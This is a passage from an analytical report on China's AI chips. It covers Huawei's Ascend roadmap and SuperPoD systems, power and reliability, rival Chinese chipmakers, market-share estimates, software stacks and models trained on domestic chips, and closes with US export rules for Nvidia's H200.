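On 17 September 2026 another rotating chairman, Wang Tao, announced that the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The 960PR is due in the third quarter, one quarter early. In its own account, which appears in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), Huawei also promises the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

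| Product | Plan in September 2025 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | On sale on time |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | In testing; volume supply at the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 chips, fourth quarter of 2026 | 1,024-chip machine shown in July |
| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | First version due in the first quarter of 2027 |
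| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Up to 15,488 chips, fourth quarter of 2027 | 4,096 chips, third and fourth quarters of 2027 |

SuperPoD is Huawei's name for a group of chips linked closely enough to work as one computer. The new dates bring the 960DT forward by nine months, but most customers would use it in a 960 SuperPoD. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, reports that the air-cooled version will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth, so these customers gain three months at most.

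The 960 SuperPoD has also shrunk to about a quarter of its planned size. It will deliver 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) at 8 bits, down from a planned 30. Huawei had promised the same 8 EFLOPS a year earlier from a full Atlas 950. Huawei hasn't explained the change. The reason could be that a smaller system is easier to build and keep running, or that it needs less memory.

The Ascend 960's specifications have changed less than its schedule. *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), an account of a press session in October, quotes Xu as saying that only the chip's timing had changed. Its memory may be a little faster than he first promised, since he said in a 2025 speech that it would have twice the 950's bandwidth, and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives 2.4 times.

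Huawei has made conflicting statements about the 950. In September it said that 950 SuperPoDs were already in large-scale commercial use. A few weeks later Xu said that those built from the 950DT, the version meant for training, were still in testing. Both could be true if the machines in use contain the 950PR, but Xu also said that not many 950PRs had reached the market yet. That is hard to reconcile with the 750,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, unless most of them arrive late in the year.

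The older SuperPoD, which uses the 910C, has the best deployment record. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of them, up from about 300 a year earlier. At full size, 1,000 would hold 384,000 chips. Huawei clearly states that these systems use the 910C, although 董 attributes them to the 950.

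### Linking hundreds of chips into one machine

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and in Nvidia's systems they do this fastest within a single rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 Blackwell chips with copper cables, and each chip can send 0.9 terabytes a second to the others. Each can send only 0.1 terabytes a second outside the rack, so developers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside it. Huawei's approach is to enlarge the group of chips that share these faster connections.

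Huawei's first large system, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, went on sale in March 2025. Huawei also rents it out through its cloud as the CloudMatrix 384. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes 48 servers with eight Ascend 910Cs each. The servers fill 12 racks, according to *StrataCL* (2026), and are joined by two levels of switches, one linking the chips within a server and the other linking the servers. Each chip can send 0.4 terabytes a second to any of the 383 others. A chip in Nvidia's rack can send data more than twice as fast, but only to 71 others.

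Copper can't cover those distances. Xu says it can join two cabinets at most, so Huawei uses optical links between cabinets. A module at one end turns the electrical signal into light, a glass fibre carries it, and a module at the other end turns it back. Huawei says its newer links reach more than 200 metres. But the modules consume power and can fail.

Huawei runs the links with its own protocol, UnifiedBus, which lets chips read one another's memory directly. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm, says data can pass from the local network to the wider one in about 150 nanoseconds, while switching between Nvidia's two protocols takes at least a microsecond. The CloudMatrix still has separate networks for traffic within a SuperPoD, traffic between SuperPoDs and connections to the rest of the data centre, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).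 The designers kept the network between SuperPoDs so existing software would work without changes.

The CloudMatrix delivers up to 300 PFLOPS at 16 bits. An NVL72 with Blackwell chips delivers about 180, so Huawei gets 1.7 times the performance from 5.3 times as many chips.

At full size, the much more ambitious Atlas 950 would link 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and a further layer of switches joins eight groups. With 384 chips, Huawei could let every chip send data to every other at full speed, but Epoch AI points out that it can't do so at this scale. Distant chips share links that may be congested, so software has to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second per chip, but that figure adds both directions together and measures only how fast a chip can exchange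 data with the network. A better measure would be how fast data can cross from one half of the machine to the other, which Huawei hasn't published.

Xu said the Atlas 950 had 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. Nvidia was then counting each Rubin as two processors, and has since renamed the system NVL72. If each Rubin counts as one, the Atlas has 114 times as many chips. By Huawei's figures, one Rubin therefore has the computing power of 17 Ascend 950DTs.

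Joining 64 of these SuperPoDs would produce what Huawei calls a SuperCluster, with 524,288 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* puts its floor area at 64,000 square metres, excluding power and cooling equipment. One SuperCluster would need far more 950DTs than the 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Xu said in October that a cluster of 256,000 chips, about half the size, was being installed and tested. If it used only 950DTs, it would still take most of a year's supply.

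Huawei also says that larger groups of chips waste less computing time. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) reports Huawei executive Yang Chaobin's claim that UnifiedBus raises the useful share of a 100,000-chip cluster's arithmetic from 20% to 35%, a gain of 1.75 times. The press text in 财经网 claims a gain of 2.75 times, based on a Huawei simulation that compared SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips with ordinary eight-chip servers.

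The same text says that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in the older design. If the share were exactly 40%, eliminating all of it would speed up training by only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.4} \approx 1.67$$

Yang's figure would require communication to take at least 43% of the time and Huawei to eliminate all of it. The simulated gain would require communication to take at least 64% of the time. Yang's figure is possible but optimistic, and the larger simulated gain needs confirmation from measurements of a real training run.

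### Electricity

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for an NVL72 with Blackwell chips. Dividing performance by power gives

$$\frac{300}{560} \approx 0.54 \qquad \frac{180}{145} \approx 1.24$$

Huawei's system needs about 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same arithmetic, and about 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth. Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, so Huawei would have to improve quickly to keep the gap from growing.

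China can afford this inefficiency because the extra electricity costs far less than the chips. Nvidia racks would need about 240 kilowatts to match a CloudMatrix, which uses 320 kilowatts more, or an extra 2.8 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that extra power costs about $170,000 a year. The 384 chips alone would cost $7.7 million if each cost $20,000. Halving the electricity price would reduce the annual bill for the extra power by a little over 1% of the chips' cost.

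Cheap electricity doesn't offset the number of chips Huawei's method requires. A CloudMatrix contains 768 processor dies and 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while Blackwell racks with the same arithmetic performance would need about 240 dies and 960 stacks. Huawei therefore uses more than three times as many of both, and China is shorter of these parts than of generating capacity.

A data centre also needs all its power delivered to a single site. Liao said the design of local grids was one reason for planning clusters of around 200,000 chips, which he called a relatively conservative number. At the CloudMatrix's rate of nearly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 200,000 chips would draw about 290 megawatts. Operators can build more sites, but chips at different sites exchange data more slowly, which makes them harder to use for one training run.

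Huawei will reduce the power used by optical links in its 960 SuperPoD by using 5,500 of its new Hi-ONE modules, which sit about 5 centimetres from the chip, instead of 48,000 ordinary ones. It says this will save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips.

### Failures in large systems

A fault in one chip can stop a training run that uses thousands. If each chip, with its share of the links, failed once every five years on average, a system of 384 chips would have a failure about every five days, one of 8,192 chips about every five hours, and one of 256,000 chips about every ten minutes. Operators regularly save copies of the model so that they can restart from the last one, but each restart loses some work.

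Huawei has published design claims about reliability but few measurements. Xu said in 2025 that the company had made optical links 100 times more reliable, and that its equipment could detect a faulty light path within about 100 nanoseconds and switch to another. For the 960 SuperPoD, Huawei promises twice the time between failures and 99.8% availability. That availability would allow about 17.5 hours of downtime a year, which could be one long breakdown or 210 five-minute interruptions. The short interruptions would be much worse for training if each one forced a restart.

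### The other chip designers

Two of China's largest internet companies design chips mainly for their own data centres. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000 accelerators in 2025, the second most of any Chinese supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000. Each company is a guaranteed first customer for its own chips, and its engineers can adapt the chips and the software to each other.

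Cambricon, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also shipped about 116,000 accelerators. It sells to internet companies that don't want to depend on Huawei. The research firm TrendForce expects Cambricon and Huawei to lead the growth in domestic sales this year. Hygon shipped 83,000 accelerators. It began with processor technology licensed from AMD and also sells ordinary server processors, so it already has customers in government and state-owned companies.

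Moore Threads and Biren are much smaller. Moore Threads, founded by a former head of Nvidia's China business, makes both AI chips and gaming graphics cards. Biren designs larger accelerators for data centres. Neither appears by name in the 2025 ranking, so each probably shipped fewer accelerators than Iluvatar CoreX, the smallest company listed, which shipped 49,000.

TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, although manufacturing capacity and memory are both short.

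### Units and market shares

Estimates agree that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is collapsing, but they disagree about where it started.

| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Accelerators | Nvidia 40% | Nvidia 8% |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | AI servers | All foreign suppliers 34% | All foreign suppliers 21% |
| Tom's Hardware, August 2026 | Accelerators, by units | Nvidia 55%, Huawei 20%, AMD 4% | Chinese suppliers 90% |

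*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026), which reports the June figures, divides the Chinese share into 56% for chip companies and 23% for internet companies' own designs. Tom's Hardware credits its 2025 data to a Chinese news site in the text and to TrendForce in the table. If TrendForce produced both sets of figures, it probably counted different things, since one gives foreign companies 34% of the market in 2025 and the other 59%.

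Nvidia may now be selling almost nothing new in China through official channels. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that its share there was zero. Xu said more cautiously in October that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in the sales Huawei could count. Neither statement reliably accounts for smuggled chips.

The estimates of Huawei's output are closer together. Tom's Hardware lists 812,000 accelerators for 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000, rising to 1.5 million in 2026. The figure of 2.2 million Nvidia chips for China in 2025 is harder to believe. Epoch AI counts only 4.5 million Nvidia units worldwide that year, so China would have bought almost half of them despite the export controls. The 2.2 million may include weaker cards that Epoch AI leaves out.

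A count of units treats a weak card and a powerful accelerator as equal. In a total of 2.2 million Nvidia chips and 812,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, Huawei would have 27% of the units. If the Nvidia chips were all H20s, each with 15% of an H100's computing power, Huawei's chips would provide about 66% of the total computing power. If they were all H200s, Huawei's share would be about 23%.

The worldwide comparison is less favourable to Huawei. Epoch AI converts each chip's arithmetic into H100 equivalents, counting a 910C as about 0.79 and a 950 as about 0.51. On its estimates of this year's output, that gives

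$$430{,}000 \times 0.79 + 1{,}070{,}000 \times 0.51 \approx 880{,}000$$

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips, with less than 4% as much computing power, or at most 6% if Epoch AI's uncertain inputs all favour Huawei. The comparison uses published speeds, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to achieve a smaller share of their published speed in practice than Nvidia's do.

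Chinese suppliers could plausibly win nearly the whole domestic market while their customers get fewer accelerators. The 2025 table implies about 1.64 million Chinese chips in a market of 4 million. The 83% growth that TrendForce forecasts would bring that to 3 million this year. If those made up 90% of the market, the whole market would be about 3.3 million chips, a sixth smaller than last year's. This is only a rough check, because TrendForce's forecast may cover a narrower group of chips.

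Market share is also poor evidence of a chip's quality while Washington and Beijing both restrict what buyers can choose. Huawei could lead the market even if few customers would prefer its chip to Nvidia's B300. Many developers who can still choose prefer Nvidia. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones more for running them.

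Sales abroad would be a better test, because many foreign buyers can also get Nvidia's products. Xu says Huawei has supplied a few countries in very small numbers and has no plans to expand fully abroad while it can't meet demand at home. It reserves those exports for customers who can't buy from its competitors or who insist on a second supplier.

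## Software and the models trained on Chinese chips

Leading Chinese laboratories that still train on Nvidia chips do so partly because much of their software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Chinese developers can now run models for very large numbers of users on domestic chips. A few have also trained large models on them, which is harder, and they have published less about it.

A company that describes a model as "trained on domestic chips" may mean all of the training or only part of it. Pretraining, the initial training on trillions of tokens, usually takes most of the computing power. Post-training then adjusts the pretrained model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good results.

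### From a model's code to the chip

Researchers usually write models in PyTorch, a programming framework in which one line can tell the computer to multiply two huge matrices. PyTorch runs that line by calling a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on one type of chip. The kernel cuts the matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's small, fast on-board memory, gives each tile to a group of circuits and fetches the next tiles while those circuits are busy. Nvidia's CUDA includes a language and compiler for writing kernels, and large libraries of kernels that Nvidia's engineers have already tuned.

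Moving an ordinary model to another chip can be easy, because an adapter can redirect PyTorch's standard operations to the new chip's own library. It is harder when the model uses operations that the library lacks or performs badly. Leading laboratories invent new kinds of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) and write their own CUDA kernels for them, so the newest models tend to be the hardest to move. A kernel tuned for Nvidia also suits the Ascend 910C poorly, because that chip has one set of circuits for matrices and a separate, relatively weak set for simpler element-by-element work. Engineers therefore have to divide the work differently.

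Communication between chips needs new code too. Nvidia's NCCL library combines results from thousands of processors along routes that suit Nvidia's networks. Huawei's equivalent, HCCL, has to suit the fast links inside a SuperPoD and the slower ones between SuperPoDs.

Number formats cause a different problem because DeepSeek releases its main models in an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C doesn't handle natively. An operator can widen the numbers to 16 bits, which doubles the memory they use, or convert them to 8-bit integers and check that the answers haven't got worse. The engineers who ran DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 chose integers.

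Debugging may be the most tedious part. A faulty kernel can run without crashing but return slightly wrong numbers that spoil a training run weeks later. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when China Telecom's engineers changed how their system handled long documents, they ran it with and without the change for eight steps and checked that the model's main error measure differed by no more than 0.00053. Engineers can often find someone who has already solved a strange CUDA error, but Ascend has far fewer users to ask.

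### CANN, MindSpore and FlagOS

Huawei's replacement for CUDA is CANN, which includes a kernel language, a compiler, tuned libraries and HCCL. Developers can use it through an adapter for PyTorch or through MindSpore, Huawei's own framework. MindSpore fits the hardware more closely, but most researchers publish their code for PyTorch, so a team that chooses MindSpore has to reimplement many new techniques itself.

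Tuning makes a very large difference. *Xing4.0-29B跑出轻量级Agent模型新路径* (罗, 2026) reports that China Telecom trained a small model on the 910C 96% faster than the software allowed out of the box. The speech-technology company iFlytek said in 2025 that Ascend chips were at first only 20% as efficient as Nvidia's for training reasoning models, and that work with Huawei had raised this to nearly 80%. A customer without help from Huawei's engineers might get much less from the same chip.

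For inference, Huawei has mostly worked with existing software. It contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Huawei's Hu Ting compared the mechanism to a universal socket that lets different chips connect to the same software (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, in the state-run Global Times). Developers can keep the program they know while Huawei supplies the kernels, the low-level code that runs on its chips.

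FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, aims to give the whole industry a common software layer. China has more than a dozen accelerator designers, and each would otherwise need its own equivalent of CUDA. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS supports 35 chips from 21 makers and that developers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. Those figures measure whether a model runs, and making it run fast is much harder. A common layer probably helps the smaller chipmakers most, since they can't afford to hire hundreds of engineers to write kernels.

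### China Telecom's Xing 4

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, has published the most detailed account of pretraining on Chinese chips. Its Xing4.1-Preview model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The company formally released the model on 4 December 2026, and developers could already download its weights by then, according to IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026). Hu and colleagues, who include Huawei staff, say the pretraining ran on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with the MindSpore framework.

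The developers designed the model to suit the 910C, which is strong at multiplying matrices but has less memory bandwidth to spare. They chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones because wider layers mean bigger multiplications and fewer small operations between them. This raised training speed by about 10%.

The team also changed how the chips share the work. The usual method gives each group of chips a few layers and passes data along like an assembly line, which leaves some groups idle at the start and end of each step. The team instead spread every layer across the chips within a SuperPoD and sent only combined results between SuperPoDs. In tests on 1,024 chips, with documents of about 262,000 tokens, this cut a training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Removing duplicated calculations and freeing memory earlier cut it to 24.5 seconds, a third less than the original time.

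Some problems grew with the size of the cluster. Ordinary background programs on the host computers can delay one chip, which makes thousands of others wait. Keeping those programs away from the training work raised speed by 1 to 2% on 512 chips but by 5 to 10% on 8,192. Breakdowns mattered even more. According to 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026), only 81.8% of the large cluster's capacity was usable when the team first started it, and inspections and repairs eventually raised this to 99.1%. That cut the lost time from more than four hours a day to about 13 minutes.

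The technical report doesn't give benchmark scores, the number of training tokens or the length of the run. The size of the cluster does set a rough upper limit on the training computation. If all 8,192 chips spent 40% of their time on useful arithmetic, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in US rules. The report describes the software for post-training the 285-billion-parameter model but doesn't name the chips used. Only the pretraining on Ascend is well documented, though press accounts that the whole process ran on Ascend may be right.

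智东西 reported that Xing4.1-Preview came joint third for agent tasks on SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of tests, with 96.2, and third for coding with 73.3. The two leaders on agent tasks, both with 96.6, were "Flash" models, which developers build to be fast and cheap, so the ranking doesn't show that Xing matches the best Chinese models. 智东西 also reported that Xing processes long prompts 4.68 times as fast as a simpler design, but that figure comes from a simulation that includes a technique the current preview doesn't use. Without the technique, the simulated gain is 2.67 times.

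China Telecom has made similar claims before. In 2024 it said a model with a trillion parameters showed that China had achieved "total self-sufficiency" in training language models, as Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips* reported. Its next family, TeleChat3, trained on the older Ascend 910B, still trailed leading US models on important benchmarks, according to KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips*. One reason may be the size of the run. Training takes roughly

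$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters used per token} \times \text{training tokens}$$

RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* describes a TeleChat3 model that uses 4.7 billion parameters per token and says the family was trained on 15 trillion tokens. On those figures, training the model took about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than half a percent of 10²⁶.

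### Other models trained on domestic chips

| Model | Parameters | Chinese chips reported | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pretraining; post-training chips unnamed |
| China Telecom Xing4.0-29B | 29 billion | Ascend 910C, number not given | All training |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | About 50,000, maker unnamed | All training |
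| ByteDance Seed-OSS | 36 billion (2025 version) | Unnamed | Pretraining |
| Zhipu GLM-Image | 16 billion | Ascend | Training that started from an existing language model |
| iFlytek Spark | Several sizes | Ascend 910B | Training |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training by a Huawei-led team |

Meituan, best known for food delivery, has the most impressive model. Its LongCat-2.0 was the largest model anyone had fully trained on Chinese chips when it came out on 30 June, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026). It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* says this put it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It trailed Gemini and GPT-5.5 on science questions,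 competition mathematics and following instructions, sometimes by a wide margin. Meituan therefore came close to some of the best US models of the time, at least in coding, although it wasn't among China's leading laboratories.

The hardware is less certain. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attributes the 50,000-chip figure to Meituan's statement. But xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, says the company's official material neither names the chip nor gives a total, and that the number comes from Chinese media. Outsiders suspect Meituan used the Ascend 910C because the published memory size, 64 gigabytes per die, matches that chip's.

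The number of chips in a cluster is also a poor guide to the size of a training run. LongCat-2.0 was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Assuming it used 50 billion parameters for each token, training took about 10²⁵ operations. In theory, 50,000 910Cs working at 40% of their rated speed could finish that in eight days, so either the real rate was much lower or Meituan used most of the cluster for other work. Even so, 10²⁵ operations can be enough to train a capable model. Anthropic has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ (有机大橘子, 2026, *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*).

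There is less public evidence for the others. Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has confirmed pretraining its Seed-OSS series on domestic chips, but they don't say which chips or how many. The first Seed-OSS model, from August 2025, had 36 billion parameters, and ByteDance describes the work as preparation for larger runs. China Telecom's small model, Xing4.0-29B, scores 75.0 on SWE-bench Verified, another software test, against 76.0 for a similar model from Alibaba's Qwen team, so Chinese chips don't seem to have made it noticeably worse.

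Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers, trained the image generator GLM-Image on Ascend chips with MindSpore. It started from an existing language model with 9 billion parameters rather than pretraining from scratch. Zhipu's technical report on its much larger GLM-5 describes adapting the finished model to Chinese chips for inference. iFlytek says it has trained its main Spark models on Ascend since early 2024. It had more reason than most to switch early, because the US put it on the Entity List in 2019 and it couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips.

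第一财经, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in a November headline that Alibaba's Qwen was already training its next model on the group's own T-Head chips. A flagship Qwen model trained this way would be stronger evidence than any in the table, because Qwen's developers have long experience with Nvidia hardware and would be giving some of it up. The same outlet carried Huawei's announcement of the China Telecom run, *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026).

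### DeepSeek on Ascend

DeepSeek's experience shows that training models on Chinese chips is much harder than using the chips for inference. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's slowed-down H800s. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the report, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful run, so it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this, and there is still no public evidence that it has pretrained a flagship model on Ascend. Some of its Nvidia chips are also alleged to have been smuggled.

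A group including Huawei has since post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910Cs, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report, covers similar work on the DeepSeek-V4 family. Updating every parameter requires the same kinds of calculation as pretraining, so it is a proper test of the chips and software. But post-training starts with a model that already works and usually involves far fewer tokens, so hardware faults have less time to ruin the run.

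DeepSeek's inference on Ascend is much better documented. In October 2026 the company released DeepInfer, the software that runs its services, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it added the production code that serves its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, says the chip is the 950 and the published figures cover two hours of live traffic.

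In those figures, each Ascend card processed input at 33% of the rate of an unnamed rival product and generated output at 42%, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026). It earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, compared with 318 for the rival. Leaving aside electricity, an Ascend would therefore have to cost less than 37% as much as the rival to be the better buy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei was about two years behind.

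Users hardly notice the difference. Half of them waited less than 277 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 205 on the rival chip. DeepSeek kept the wait this short by storing and reusing earlier results for 97.2% of input tokens. The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 of the roughly 98,400 input tokens in an average request. At 118 yuan (about $17.60) an hour, an Ascend card would earn back Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 in 47 days, before the cost of servers, electricity and staff. This makes the Ascend profitable for a company that can't get enough of the better chip.

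Other companies can't simply copy DeepSeek's service. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) quotes Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute as saying that DeepSeek hasn't fully released the distributed storage for earlier results or the software that balances work between groups of chips. Those parts probably account for much of the speed. Zhong also says that inference moves to new hardware first because the model's parameters no longer change, so engineers can tune the code for one fixed target. Serving users from Ascend can also free DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for research, so domestic inference chips can support training indirectly.

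### MiniMax M4 and design for scarce computing power

MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, released its M4 model on 3 December 2026. Chi and Xu report that its founder, Yan Junjie, gave it 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint. 有机大橘子 reports that M4 scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which puts it twelfth overall and level with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model. Developers can't download it yet, but MiniMax plans to release the weights within weeks, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

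M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion for each token. Like most large models today, it is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many separate blocks of parameters, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This cuts the arithmetic to about a fortieth of what the model would need if it used every parameter, but all the parameters must still be stored. At 8 bits each they fill 2,740 gigabytes, so an operator needs at least 20 of Huawei's 950DTs to hold one copy. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would halve both the space and the data that the chip reads for each token. It would also make the parameters less precise, which can make answers worse if developers don't choose carefully where to use 4 bits.

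Long conversations also fill memory with working data about each earlier token, known as the KV cache. Sparse attention uses a small indexing step to pick the entries most likely to matter, so the model doesn't have to read them all. Yan says about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation, which would be about 2,000 tokens for a million-token document. MiniMax says its new design needs a quarter as much cache per token as the previous one and generates text eight times as fast.

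Hu and colleagues timed one layer of Xing 4 on a long document and found that choosing tokens and training the component that chooses them took about half of the computing time in the forward pass.

MiniMax went further and moved most of the cache from high-bandwidth memory to solid-state drives, the flash storage used in laptops. Flash is hundreds of times slower, so the model predicts which entries it will need and fetches them while an earlier layer is still calculating. This suits China well because YMTC already makes flash in large quantities.

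MiniMax says M4 on Huawei's 950DT delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, at the same speed per user. This compares two models as well as two chips. Running M4 on both chips would be a fairer test, and the GB300, which is far more powerful, would presumably win. MiniMax itself credits the architecture. Yan's claim of a 55-fold gain in overall efficiency in two months is even harder to assess, because the published improvements don't obviously add up to it.

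MiniMax says M4 makes full use of the 950DT and a T-Head system, but it doesn't say which chips the model was pretrained on. 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026) describes domestic chips only as hardware for inference. M4 therefore can't count as a model pretrained on Chinese chips, although part of its training may have run on them. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. A company can do that on chips like the 950DT and update the parameters on better ones.

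MiniMax spent the equivalent of 20% of M4's pretraining computing power on reinforcement learning and, according to 有机大橘子, wants to raise that to 50%. If other developers do the same, chips good enough only for inference will do a growing share of training.

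## Foreign chips that Chinese companies buy or rent lawfully

Chinese developers can lawfully buy the Nvidia chips that Washington licenses or rent better ones in data centres abroad. Both routes are now much narrower. Beijing has let in only a small share of the chips that the United States approved in 2026, and since 19 November 2026 large rentals have also needed a US licence.

### Chips made for China

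Each time the US rules tightened, Nvidia looked for a product that would still comply.

| Chip | Sold in China | How it differed from Nvidia's best | What stopped or limited sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, H800 | 2022–2023 | Slower links between chips | US rule of October 2023 |
| H20 | 2024–2025 | Much less arithmetic | US licence requirement in April 2025, then Chinese pressure |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 2025 | Ordinary graphics memory in place of HBM | Chinese instructions to stop buying |
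| H200 | 2026 | An older chip, but not a weakened one | Chinese import approvals |

Either the US or the Chinese government can block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, but that month the US government told it that further sales needed a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use. The administration reversed its decision in July, and in August it agreed to issue licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

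By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales, which a US ban had stopped in April, came to only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025. The ban doesn't explain why they failed to recover. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing Chinese competition.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

After meeting Xi Jinping in autumn 2025, Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, the same as the H100's and 6.7 times the H20's. Its memory is also larger and faster than the H100's.

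Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed such exports case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 40,000, are far over the TPP limit.

The conditions, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2026), are meant to protect American buyers as well as security. Exporters have to show that sales to China won't take factory capacity away from chips for US customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that forbidden organisations can't use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. The volume limit could tighten as American customers move to newer chips and buy fewer H200s.

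The testing requirement helps explain why the chips pass through the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China. Nvidia pays a 25% tariff when it brings them into the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is a more defensible way for the government to take its share.

### How many H200s China has received

Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. The China sales would amount to about 80,000 chips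 at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

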